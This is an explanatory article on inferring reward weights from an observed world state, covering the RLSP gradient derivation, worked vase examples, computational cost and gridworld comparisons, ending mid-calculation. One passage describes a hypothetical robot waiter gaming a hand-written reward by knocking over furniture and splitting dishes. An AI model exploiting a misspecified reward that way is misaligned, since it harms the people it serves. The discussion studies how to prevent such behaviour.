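# Gradient estimators for inferring a reward function from observed states in deep learning

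## Why an observed state is evidence about a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. The reward function gives each state of the world a number, higher for states the person prefers. Engineers usually write this function by hand or fit it to human feedback, but a small family of methods infers it from the state in which people have left their surroundings. People act on what they want, so a room that someone has lived in for a month differs systematically from one that nobody has touched. A program that can work out how the room got that way can recover part of what its occupant wanted.

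*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with an example in which Alice tells her robot to go to a purple door. The shortest path runs through a vase, and a robot that follows her instruction literally will break it, because she mentioned only the door. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a plain-language account of the same work, explains what the robot can infer from this. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The remaining explanation is that she has been avoiding it on purpose, so the robot should avoid it too. The robot can learn almost nothing about whether Alice likes walking on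 the room's carpets, because they would look the same whether she likes it, dislikes it or doesn't care.

A feature of an observed state is evidence of what Alice wants when it took effort to produce or preserve. Keeping a vase intact in a busy room takes some care, and few reward functions would lead Alice to take that care, so an intact vase suggests that she wants it intact. Dust gathers on the vase without any effort under almost any reward function, so it is no sign that Alice wants dust. Lindner and Shah (2021), in the blog post *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of a large house of cards. A visitor who has never seen one knows at once not to knock it down, because somebody must have worked hard to build it. These inferences depend on knowing how the world behaves when left alone. A robot that did not know that dust settles by itself might conclude that Alice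 had put it there.

People readily make such inferences. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 participants pictures of 23 rooms, each a grid of seven by seven squares with three possible goals, up to three doors and one pile of cookie crumbs. The participants had to guess which goal the person who left the crumbs had been heading for and, in rooms with several doors, which door the person had used. A model that reconstructs possible walks and gives more weight to efficient ones produced answers that correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average answers. A single pile of crumbs was often enough for these inferences, although the task was made easier by the participants knowing the possible goals in advance and knowing that everyone walked straight to one of them.

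### The vocabulary

A state $s$ describes the world at one moment, including where Alice stands and whether the vase is whole. An action $a$ is what she does next. The transition function, also called the dynamics of the environment, gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and her action.

Features, written $\phi(s)$, are numbers that describe a state. In the vase room they include the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each of the doors. The reward is a weighted sum of them,

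$$r(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \theta_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

so that a weight of −5 on broken vases takes five points off every state that contains one broken vase. To infer the reward is to find the weights $\theta$. This form is still in ordinary use: *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), on teaching robots by demonstration, adopts it unchanged.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The robot first looks at time 0, when it sees the observed state $s_0$. The person has been acting since an earlier state $s_{-T}$, where the number of steps $T$ is the horizon. The feature counts of a trajectory are its features summed over all its states. For example, if a walk has five states, two of them on carpet, and the vase breaks at the third state and stays broken, the feature counts are 2 for carpet and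 3 for broken vases. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total reward of a trajectory is the same weighted sum of its feature counts, so trajectories with the same counts have the same total reward for any weights.

The link from reward to behaviour is a model of Alice. She is Boltzmann-rational if she chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

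$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(Q_t(s, a; \theta)\big)$$

Here $Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ is roughly the total reward Alice can expect from step $t$ onward if she takes action $a$ in state $s$. If one action is worth one point more than another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it, and if it is worth five points more, about 150 times as likely. She therefore acts almost at random when her actions have nearly equal values, and almost always chooses well when the values differ greatly. The model includes this randomness because a perfect Alice would never make a mistake, so a single clumsy step would force the learner to discard every reward function under which that step was a mistake.

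The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines inverse reinforcement learning as finding the reward function that best explains a set of expert demonstrations, which are full trajectories with every state and action. It calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Boltzmann-like noise in the demonstrations helps, because the frequency of a mistake gives information about how much reward it loses, but some ambiguity remains. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one fixed environment still leave a whole set of indistinguishable rewards, and removing the ambiguity requires demonstrations under at least two sufficiently different dynamics. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes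 a similar difficulty to the carpet problem, in which any weight on a feature the demonstrator did not attend to fits the demonstrations equally well.

The model of the person has another weakness. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person already acts close to optimally, which is a poor description of anyone still learning. If Alice moved in last week, the state of the room may reflect her inexperience more than her wishes.

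### One state instead of a demonstration

The learner may see only $s_0$, or perhaps ten states from ten separate occasions, with no actions and no record of the order in which the states occurred. Methods that compare a person's observed actions with the best available ones then cannot be used. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* that the observer must infer jointly where the agent is going and where it came from. Shah and colleagues call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning from a single state.

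They state the aim as maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of weights $\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the data if those weights are the true ones. Many different pasts could have ended in $s_0$, so the likelihood adds up the probabilities of all of them, and the learner looks for the weights that make the sum as large as possible:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta), \qquad \theta^* = \operatorname{argmax}_\theta \, \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

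The logarithm does not move the maximum and makes the algebra easier.

To reproduce the argument about the vase with invented numbers, suppose Alice has two equally short routes across the room, one of them straight through the vase, and has crossed the room ten times. If she does not care about the vase, she picks either route with equal probability each time, and the vase survives with probability 1 in 1,024. That probability is even smaller if she wants the vase broken, and close to one if she strongly dislikes breaking it. The likelihood of $s_0$ therefore rises steeply as the weight on broken vases goes from zero to negative. If carpet covers both routes alike, the carpet weight does not affect this likelihood. The strength of the evidence also depends on the horizon. After a single crossing, an indifferent Alice would have left the vase whole half the time, so the intact vase would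 be weak evidence.

### Gradients and estimators

With two features, one could plot the likelihood and read off its maximum, but with hundreds the usual approach is gradient ascent. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ contains one slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as that weight increases. Gradient ascent computes these slopes, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that increases the log-likelihood, and repeats until the slopes are zero. In the invented example, if the starting weights express no preferences, the slope is clearly negative for broken vases and zero for carpets.

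Computing the exact gradient requires summing over every possible past, which no computer can do outside very small worlds. A gradient estimator instead estimates the gradient from random samples, which here are simulated trajectories. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) compares estimators mainly by their bias, their variance and the computation they require. Bias is the difference between the true gradient and the average estimate over many repetitions. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average.

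Suppose the true slope for some weight is 2. An estimator that returns 5 half the time and −1 half the time has no bias, but its variance is large enough that half its estimates have the wrong sign. An estimator that always returns 1.5 has no variance and a bias of −0.5. Averaging a hundred independent estimates cuts the variance to a hundredth but leaves the bias unchanged. High variance mostly makes learning slow, because the steps have to be small. Bias can make training stop in the wrong place, at weights where the estimated slope is zero and the true one isn't. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because the lack of bias allows guarantees of convergence, though they grant that a biased estimator can be useful if used with more care.

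### Why not write the reward down, or ask?

A reward function written by hand tends to omit preferences that the environment already satisfies, because people rarely notice them. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for every dish it serves, and more for serving sooner. This reward gives the robot reason to track dirt over the furniture, knock over the wine cabinet in its hurry, keep serving through a power cut, and split one dish into several. Nobody wants this behavior, but nobody thought to rule it out. A blanket rule against changing things is too blunt. A robot told to fetch coffee might buy a cup rather than make one, to avoid using the water and the coffee maker. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that the observed state is especially well suited to showing what should stay as it is,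 which people tend to forget to specify.

Asking people which behavior they prefer takes their time. Lindner and Shah cite 750 comparisons as the number needed to teach one simulated robot, the MuJoCo Cheetah, to run forward. They are referring to the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), where a person watches pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues report 700 queries for each simulated robot task, at three to five seconds each, or 35 minutes to an hour in total. Better tools have not reduced that time much. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an interface for comparing groups of clips yielded 601 preferences for the same robot in about 35 minutes.

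An hour of labelling is a reasonable amount of work for one skill. For their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 or so for computing. A method that uses more computation to reduce labelling therefore has little to gain on tasks like these. The case for using the observed state is stronger when there are too many preferences to list and they are so obvious that people don't think to mention them.

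There is also some evidence that people convey more by what they do than by what they write. In an experiment on choices under risk, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that about half of the subjects communicated their preferences to an AI agent better through their past choices than through written prompts, while a quarter did better with prompts. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour, even pushing a robot away, as implicit choices that carry evidence about a reward. A lived-in room is the product of thousands of such choices, but an observer sees only the room. Observing it can't fully replace asking. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, so its state is poor evidence of how clean he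 would like it to be.

### Three obstacles

An observer sees the state but not the past that led to it, and many pasts are possible. According to Chandra and colleagues, Lopez-Brau's method needed more than 300,000 simulated walks for each possible goal, even in a room of 49 squares, because most walks never pass through the spot where the crumbs lie. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), avoids sampling by summing over all pasts exactly, which works only when a computer can list every state.

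The policy also changes with $\theta$. Which pasts are plausible depends on how Alice would act, which depends on the reward weights the learner is trying to find. After each gradient ascent step, the learner needs a new policy for the new weights. It can get one in a small grid by recomputing a table, but a neural network policy needs another round of reinforcement learning at every step. Deep RLSP, the version by Lindner and colleagues for simulated robots, therefore has to keep retraining its policy as the reward weights change.

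A single observed state provides little evidence about which features matter. RLSP relies on features that its designers chose by hand. Lindner and colleagues warn that if a neural network learned the features instead, as would be natural in deep learning, it would probably arrive at a degenerate reward, such as one point for being in exactly the state $s_0$ and nothing for any other. Such a reward can explain the observation very well but is useless to a robot that has to move. The features therefore have to come from a source other than the observed state.

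## The exact gradient of an observed state's probability

Shah and Krasheninnikov first imagine doing inverse reinforcement learning on every past that could have led to the observed state, then pooling the results. No computer could do this, but the exact RLSP gradient is very similar. It is an average of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning gradients, one for each possible past, and in a small world a computer can calculate it without listing the pasts. The derivation first reduces the problem to single trajectories, then finds the gradient for one trajectory.

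### Averaging over possible pasts

Write $\tau$ for a trajectory $s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, a_{-1}, s_0$ that ends in the observed state. The probability of $s_0$ is the sum of $p(\tau \mid \theta)$ over all such trajectories. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \ln f = \nabla f / f$, and using this rule twice gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)} \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta\, p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_\tau \frac{p(\tau \mid \theta)}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)}\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

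The fraction in the middle is the conditional probability of the past given the present, since every trajectory in the sum ends in $s_0$. Statisticians call this result Fisher's identity. Each past contributes the direction that would make it more probable, weighted by its probability given $s_0$ and the current reward estimate. The identity is exact for every $\theta$, but the weights depend on $\theta$, so the learner has to recompute them after every step.

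### The gradient of one trajectory

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of its starting state, the probabilities of Alice's choices and the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Only the probabilities of her choices depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of $\ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$ is the sum of $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the steps from $-T$ to $-1$.

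Those choice probabilities come from the soft Bellman equations, which define the value of an action and the value of a state in terms of each other:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a), \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big).$$

The recursion starts from $V_1 = 0$ and runs backwards in time, so Alice in this model plans only as far as the moment when the robot looks. It replaces the maximum over action values in the ordinary Bellman equations with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This is never smaller than the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 0.69 for two actions.

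Economists use an equivalent model called dynamic discrete choice. Their agent always takes the best option, but a private random shock changes each option's appeal at each moment. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models give the same values and choice probabilities when the shocks are suitably scaled. A record of states and actions therefore can't show whether Alice chooses at random or has passing whims that the robot cannot see.

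The derivation needs the gradient of the soft value. Differentiating the log-sum-exp brings back the policy as a set of weights:

$$\nabla_\theta V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta Q_t(s,a) = \phi(s) + \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla_\theta V_{t+1}(s').$$

Unrolling this to time 0 gives the expected sum of the features Alice meets if she starts in $s$ at time $t$ and follows her policy. This is the expected feature count $F_t(s)$, so $\nabla_\theta V_t(s) = F_t(s)$. For example, if the weight on broken vases rises by 0.01 and Alice expects to spend three steps with a broken vase, her expected reward rises by 0.03. Her policy also changes slightly, but it already maximized her soft value, so the change has no first-order effect on that value.

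Since $\ln \pi_t = Q_t - V_t$, the gradient for one choice is

$$g_t(s_t, a_t) = \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) = \phi(s_t) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\, F_{t+1}(s') - F_t(s_t).$$

This is the feature count to expect once Alice has settled on $a_t$, minus the count to expect before she chose. An action that leads to more broken vases than her average action is evidence for a higher weight on broken vases. Shah and colleagues add up these differences over the trajectory and regroup the terms into a more familiar form:

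$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \underbrace{\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t)}_{\text{observed feature counts}} - \underbrace{F_{-T}(s_{-T})}_{\text{expected feature counts}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \Big( \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\, F_{t+1}(s') - F_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \Big)}_{\text{transition correction}}$$

The "observed" feature counts are those along the trajectory $\tau$, which in RLSP is only a hypothesis about the past. The difference between observed and expected feature counts raises the weight of any feature that occurs more often in $\tau$ than expected under the current reward estimate from the same starting state.

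The transition correction removes the effect of luck from the observed counts. Suppose carrying a tray past the vase has a one in ten chance of breaking it, and Alice does this once and breaks it. The observed count of broken vases is 1, but the expected count given her choice to walk past was 0.1, so the correction is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. Adding the correction to the observed count gives 0.1, the risk she accepted. In a deterministic world, each action has only one possible result, so the correction is zero.

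Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms omit this correction. The original algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues (2010) only subtracts expected from observed feature counts. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows where the derivation drops the correction. Dropping it is valid if the outcomes in the demonstrations occur exactly as often as the transition probabilities prescribe. A finite sample need not satisfy this condition, but Gleave and Toyer consider it a reasonable approximation for a large set of demonstrations. Shah and colleagues, who infer rewards from a single observed state, found the approximate gradient insufficient for their purposes and so derived the exact one. Deep RLSP later omitted the correction.

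The derivation uses the linear form of the reward only when it replaces $\nabla_\theta r(s)$ by $\phi(s)$. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) applies the same recursion to any differentiable reward, including a neural network. The expected feature count then becomes an expected sum of reward gradients. Linear rewards have an extra justification, because the fitted policy is the most random one that reproduces the demonstrator's feature counts. Gleave and Toyer note that nonlinear rewards lack this justification but seem to work well in practice.

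### The vase, worked in full

The smallest version of the vase problem has two states, intact and broken, and two actions, leave and break. Once the vase is broken, neither action changes anything. The only feature is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise, so $\theta$ is a single number, negative if Alice dislikes broken vases. The vase starts intact, and $T$ steps later the robot finds it intact.

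For $T = 1$ Alice makes one choice. If she leaves the vase, its final state is worth 0 to her, and if she breaks it, $\theta$. Both values carry the same additive constant, which cancels. The probability that she leaves it is

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^\theta}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\theta} \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = -\frac{e^\theta}{1 + e^\theta}.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the gradient is −0.5. The three-part formula gives the same value, 0 − 0.5 + 0, because the only possible past contains no broken vase, an indifferent Alice would produce 0.5 broken vases on average, and the world is deterministic.

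Longer horizons are easiest with a result that Gleave and Toyer prove for deterministic worlds with a fixed starting state. There the probability of a trajectory is simply the exponential of its total reward, divided by a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Only one sequence of actions keeps the vase intact, which is to leave it every time, for a total reward of 0. In every other sequence the vase is broken for the last $m$ states, where $m$ lies between 1 and $T$, and the total reward is $m\theta$. There are $2^{m-1}$ such sequences for each $m$, because the $m-1$ actions after the break can be anything. So

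$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z}, \quad Z = 1 + \sum_{m=1}^{T} 2^{m-1} e^{m\theta}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\theta} \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = -\frac{1}{Z} \sum_{m=1}^{T} m\, 2^{m-1} e^{m\theta}.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the constant $Z$ is $2^T$, and the gradient simplifies to $-(T - 1 + 2^{-T})$. For $T = 10$ that is about −9.0. An indifferent Alice breaks the vase at each step with probability one half, so she usually breaks it early. On average the vase is broken in nine of the ten states after the start, whereas the robot sees a vase that was never broken.

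| Horizon $T$ | Chance of an intact vase if $\theta = 0$ | Gradient at $\theta = 0$ | Best $\theta$ with a standard normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.73 |
| 5 | 0.031 | −4.03 | −1.08 |
| 10 | 0.001 | −9.00 | −1.16 |

The last column needs a prior because the likelihood has no finite maximum. $Z$ falls towards 1 as $\theta$ becomes more negative, so the probability of an intact vase rises towards 1 and the gradient is negative everywhere. Gradient ascent on the likelihood alone would never converge. For $T = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, it takes about 1,500 steps to reach $\theta = -5$ and about 220,000 to reach $\theta = -10$. Logistic regression has the same problem when its two classes are perfectly separable. The likelihood would have a finite maximum if the robot also saw some broken vases. For example, if it saw ten such rooms after one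 step each, nine with an intact vase and one with a broken one, the likelihood would peak at $\theta = \ln(1/9)$, or about −2.2.

Shah and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the weights, so they add the gradient of the log prior to the gradient of the log-likelihood. For a standard normal prior, the added term is $-\theta$. With $T = 1$, the two gradients cancel where $\theta = -e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, at about −0.40. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the same observation gives about −3.4. Observing an intact vase therefore determines the weight's sign, but the weight's magnitude depends heavily on the prior.

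The estimate grows more slowly with the horizon than one might expect. The gradient at zero more than doubles between $T = 5$ and $T = 10$, yet the estimate only moves from −1.08 to −1.16, and even an unlimited horizon would take it only to about −1.17. A vase that breaks early stays broken for the rest of the period, so an early break would greatly reduce Alice's total reward even if she only mildly disliked broken vases. She would therefore spare the vase early on anyway, so the early steps do little to distinguish mild dislike from strong. Most of the remaining evidence comes from the last few steps, when breaking the vase would have reduced her reward only a little.

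With the vase intact, there is only one possible past, so there is nothing to average over. Averaging matters if the robot finds the vase broken. For $T = 2$, three pasts lead there: break then leave, break then break, and leave then break. At $\theta = 0$ they are equally likely, and their counts of broken states are 2, 2 and 1, an average of 5/3. The expected count from the start is 5/4, so the gradient is 5/3 − 5/4, or about +0.42. At $\theta = 1$, leave then break would have a weight of only 0.16, because an Alice who enjoys broken vases would probably not have waited.

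Not knowing the past has another consequence. In a deterministic world the log-likelihood of a full demonstration is a linear function of $\theta$ minus the convex function $\ln Z$, so it is concave and has no false summits. For a single state, the linear function gives way to another log-sum-exp, and the difference of two convex functions can have several peaks. Suppose Alice had three possible walks: to the door over carpet, to the door over tiles, or no walk at all. The only feature totals +1 for the carpet walk, −1 for the tile walk and 0 for staying put. If the robot finds her at the door,

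$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{e^\theta + e^{-\theta}}{1 + e^\theta + e^{-\theta}}.$$

This is lowest at $\theta = 0$ and rises in both directions. The gradient at zero is zero, so a learner that starts there without a prior stays there. A learner that starts slightly to one side infers more and more strongly that Alice loves carpet or that she loves tiles, depending on the side. An exact gradient therefore guarantees the correct uphill direction at the current weights, but the peak the learner reaches may depend on where it started.

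### Computing the average without listing the pasts

Five actions over 20 steps make about 95 trillion action sequences, so a program cannot go through the possible pasts one at a time. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) infer rewards from summaries of behavior, such as where a walker started and how many steps it took to reach the goal. Their exact method adds up the likelihood over every plausible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. On grids 9 and 11 squares wide, they had to exclude walks of more than 12 steps to keep the computation feasible.

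RLSP avoids enumerating every path by using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. Two paths that reach the same state at the same time have the same possible futures, so the algorithm can merge them there. It makes four passes over the states, two backwards in time and two forwards.

1. **Values and policy, backwards.** The soft Bellman equations give $Q_t$, $V_t$ and $\pi_t$ for every state, from time 0 back to $-T$.

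2. **Expected feature counts, backwards.** Starting from $F_0(s) = \phi(s)$,
$$F_t(s) = \phi(s) + \sum_{a,s'} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{t+1}(s').$$

3. **State probabilities, forwards.** Starting from a known or assumed distribution $p_{-T}$ over the initial state,
$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

4. **Accumulated gradients, forwards.** Starting from $G_{-T}(s) = 0$,
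$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \big( p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s) \big).$$

The gradient is then $G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$. $G_t(s)$ is the sum, over all pasts that reach $s$ at time $t$, of each past's probability times its gradient so far. This sum is the derivative of $p_t(s)$ with respect to $\theta$, and differentiating the recursion for $p$ with the product rule gives the recursion for $G$.

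We can check this on the vase with $T = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, where the policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. The backward pass gives $F_0 = 0$ for intact and 1 for broken, so $F_{-1}(\text{intact}) = 0.5$. Leaving the vase therefore has $g = 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, and breaking it has $g = 1 - 0.5 = +0.5$. The forward pass gives both final states probability 0.5, with $G_0 = -0.25$ for intact and $+0.25$ for broken. The two values of $G_0$ sum to zero because the probabilities must sum to one. Dividing −0.25 by 0.5 gives the gradient of −0.5 again.

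### What one gradient costs

Let there be $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $d$ features. At each time step, the passes for the values and for $p$ need roughly one multiplication for every combination of state, action and next state. The passes for $F$ and $G$ need $d$, since they carry one number for each feature. A gradient therefore takes about

$$2(d+1)\, T\, |A|\, |S|^2$$

multiplications. The cost is linear in the horizon, where listing the pasts would have been exponential. If each action has only a few possible results, the program can skip the impossible ones, and one factor of $|S|$ shrinks to that small number. Even so, the program has to repeat all four passes after every step of gradient ascent.

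The number of states is a much greater problem than the horizon. A room with 25 positions for Alice and ten objects, each either whole or broken, has $25 \times 2^{10}$ = 25,600 states. With five actions, 12 features and $T = 10$, the full formula takes about 850 billion multiplications, though a deterministic room would need only about 33 million, which is easy for a laptop. But every further object doubles the number of states. Twenty objects make 26 million states, and 30 make 27 billion, for which storing a single number per state takes over 200 gigabytes. A real room holds far more than 30 things, most of which can be in more than two conditions.

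The problem is even worse for continuous quantities, such as the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints. Even a crude table with ten levels for each of ten readings would have ten billion entries, so for such robots Lindner and colleagues average over a sample of simulated pasts instead.

### Sampling reward weights instead

Gradient ascent produces one set of weights. To capture the range of plausible weights, Shah and colleagues also described an algorithm that samples from the posterior $p(\theta \mid s_0)$, which is proportional to $p(s_0 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, the algorithm proposes new weights near the current ones, computes their policy by soft value iteration and evaluates their posterior probability. It always moves to the new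 weights if they are more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. To save time, it starts each policy computation from the value function of the current weights.

This needs neither $F$ nor $G$, since the walk uses no gradient. But without a gradient the proposals are undirected, and each one requires a full policy computation even if the algorithm then rejects it. In their initial experiments, Shah and colleagues found the method slower and noisier than gradient-based RLSP and did not test it further. They had also reduced the samples to their mean, which discards most of the information in the posterior, so their result is little evidence of how useful the full distribution would have been.

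The full posterior would have been quite useful in the vase example. With $T = 1$ and a standard normal prior, the best single estimate of the weight is −0.40, which suggests that Alice mildly dislikes broken vases. But the full posterior still gives a probability of about one in three that the weight is positive and she likes them. With $T = 10$, the estimate is −1.16 and that probability falls below one in a thousand. The point estimates alone don't show this large difference in confidence.

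Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found something similar in their grids, where the features were types of terrain. In one representative case, they could estimate the ratio between two terrain penalties well from the walkers' step counts, but the penalties' overall scale remained uncertain. A point estimate would not have shown this uncertainty. They then applied the approach to people searching drop-down menus, using little more than the time each search took. From the posterior, they estimated that an eye fixation lasted around 260 milliseconds, but the time needed to select an item and the chance of remembering the menu's layout remained uncertain.

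Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could use such information to plan cautiously where the weights are uncertain, or to ask Alice about them. It could also ask her about features whose weights are certain but conflict with the reward she specified.

Sampling the weights still becomes slow when there are many states, because each proposal needs a value for $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, and computing that exactly takes a pass over every state. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski reduce the computation by simulating 1,000 walks for each candidate reward and checking how well they match the observation. This works when the observation is a step count, because many different walks have the same count. But 1,000 simulations might never produce the exact state of a cluttered room, and the estimated likelihood would then be zero for almost every candidate. According to Gleave and Toyer, Bayesian inverse reinforcement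 learning had by 2022 worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small worlds with a finite set of states.

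## What a single state can and cannot reveal

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, rooms divided into squares and small enough that a computer can sum over every possible past. The gradient there is exact, so a wrong inference must come from the evidence, the model of Alice, or a setting such as the features or the prior, not from bad sampling or a poorly trained network. Approximating the gradient seems to do little harm in worlds this small. Lindner and colleagues later found that Deep RLSP, with the same hand-chosen features, recovers the desired behavior in all of these worlds where exact RLSP does.

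A robot that followed only the inferred reward would make a dull test. That reward usually ranks $s_0$ highest, so the robot would stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore gave each world a true reward and a specified reward that leaves part of the true one out. The robot plans with a weighted sum of the inferred and specified rewards,

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}},$$

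and its score is the true reward it collects, as a fraction of what the best policy would collect.

Shah and colleagues compared this robot with one that follows the specified reward alone and with two that are penalized for changing things. One uses a deviation penalty, which grows with $\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s_0) \rVert$, the distance between the current features and those of the observed state. The other uses relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 and which penalizes a robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Neither penalty depends on what Alice did before the robot arrived. Shah and colleagues tuned the trade-off with the specified reward for every method.

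### Five small worlds

In the main comparison, RLSP knows the state in which Alice started. The easiest world is the vase room, where the specified reward is only for reaching the purple door. RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight, so the robot walks around the vase. Penalizing changes to features or the loss of reachable states has the same effect, because breaking the vase changes a feature and makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. RLSP also mistakenly infers that Alice likes carpets and gives them a small positive weight, because most of the sensible walks from her starting point to her door happen to cross carpet.

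The next world adds a toy train that runs around a track by itself and breaks if anyone steps on it. RLSP gives broken trains a negative weight and gives the train's position no weight, because a preference about its position would not help explain $s_0$. The deviation penalty fails badly here because it leads the robot to break the train immediately, which stops the position features from changing. Relative reachability avoids this because a broken train cannot be repaired.

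In the apple world, Alice started with an empty basket, and the robot finds two apples in it. The specified reward is zero, so the robot has to infer the whole task. RLSP gives a positive weight to apples in the basket, a negative weight to apples on the trees and a small positive weight to carrying an apple. The last two weights are spurious, but the robot still harvests apples as it should. The penalties can only subtract points, so a robot that has them but no specified task does best by doing nothing.

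The battery world has an unbreakable train that stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries and one is left. In the easy version, the specified reward includes keeping the train running. In the hard version, it covers only the purple door. Both penalties count picking up a battery as a side effect, so they work in the easy version only if the penalty is small, and they fail in the hard version. RLSP solves both versions, with the robot waiting at the purple door and leaving only to deliver the battery.

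In the last world the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken but directly on the robot's route. RLSP infers a weight near zero for broken vases, and the robot breaks the vase. With either of the two penalties, the robot leaves the vase intact.

| World | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP, start known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | fails | works | works | works |
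| Toy train | fails | fails | works | works |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Batteries, easy | works | works if penalty is small | works if penalty is small | works |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Far-away vase | fails | works | works | fails |

Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to display the method's properties, so the number of successes doesn't show how often it would work in a real house. RLSP does better than the penalties when Alice wanted something changed, and worse when she never had a chance to show what she wanted. The penalties protect the far-away vase without any evidence about it, and would do the same for an old cardboard box in that corner.

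### Where Alice started

A robot will rarely know the state of a room before its owner began to act. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a uniform prior, which treats every starting state as equally likely. With this prior, a robot using RLSP avoids breaking the far-away vase, because Alice might have started at the purple door. Her shortest route from there to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase is evidence that she prefers not to break it.

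The same change weakens the inference in the ordinary vase room, and a small calculation shows why. Let $q$ be the probability that Alice's starting point gave her one real choice between breaking the vase and leaving it, as in the one-step example of the previous section. Otherwise the vase was out of her reach. Then

$$p(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = 1 - q + \frac{q}{1 + e^\theta}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\theta} \ln p(\text{intact} \mid \theta)\Big|_{\theta=0} = -\frac{q}{4 - 2q}.$$

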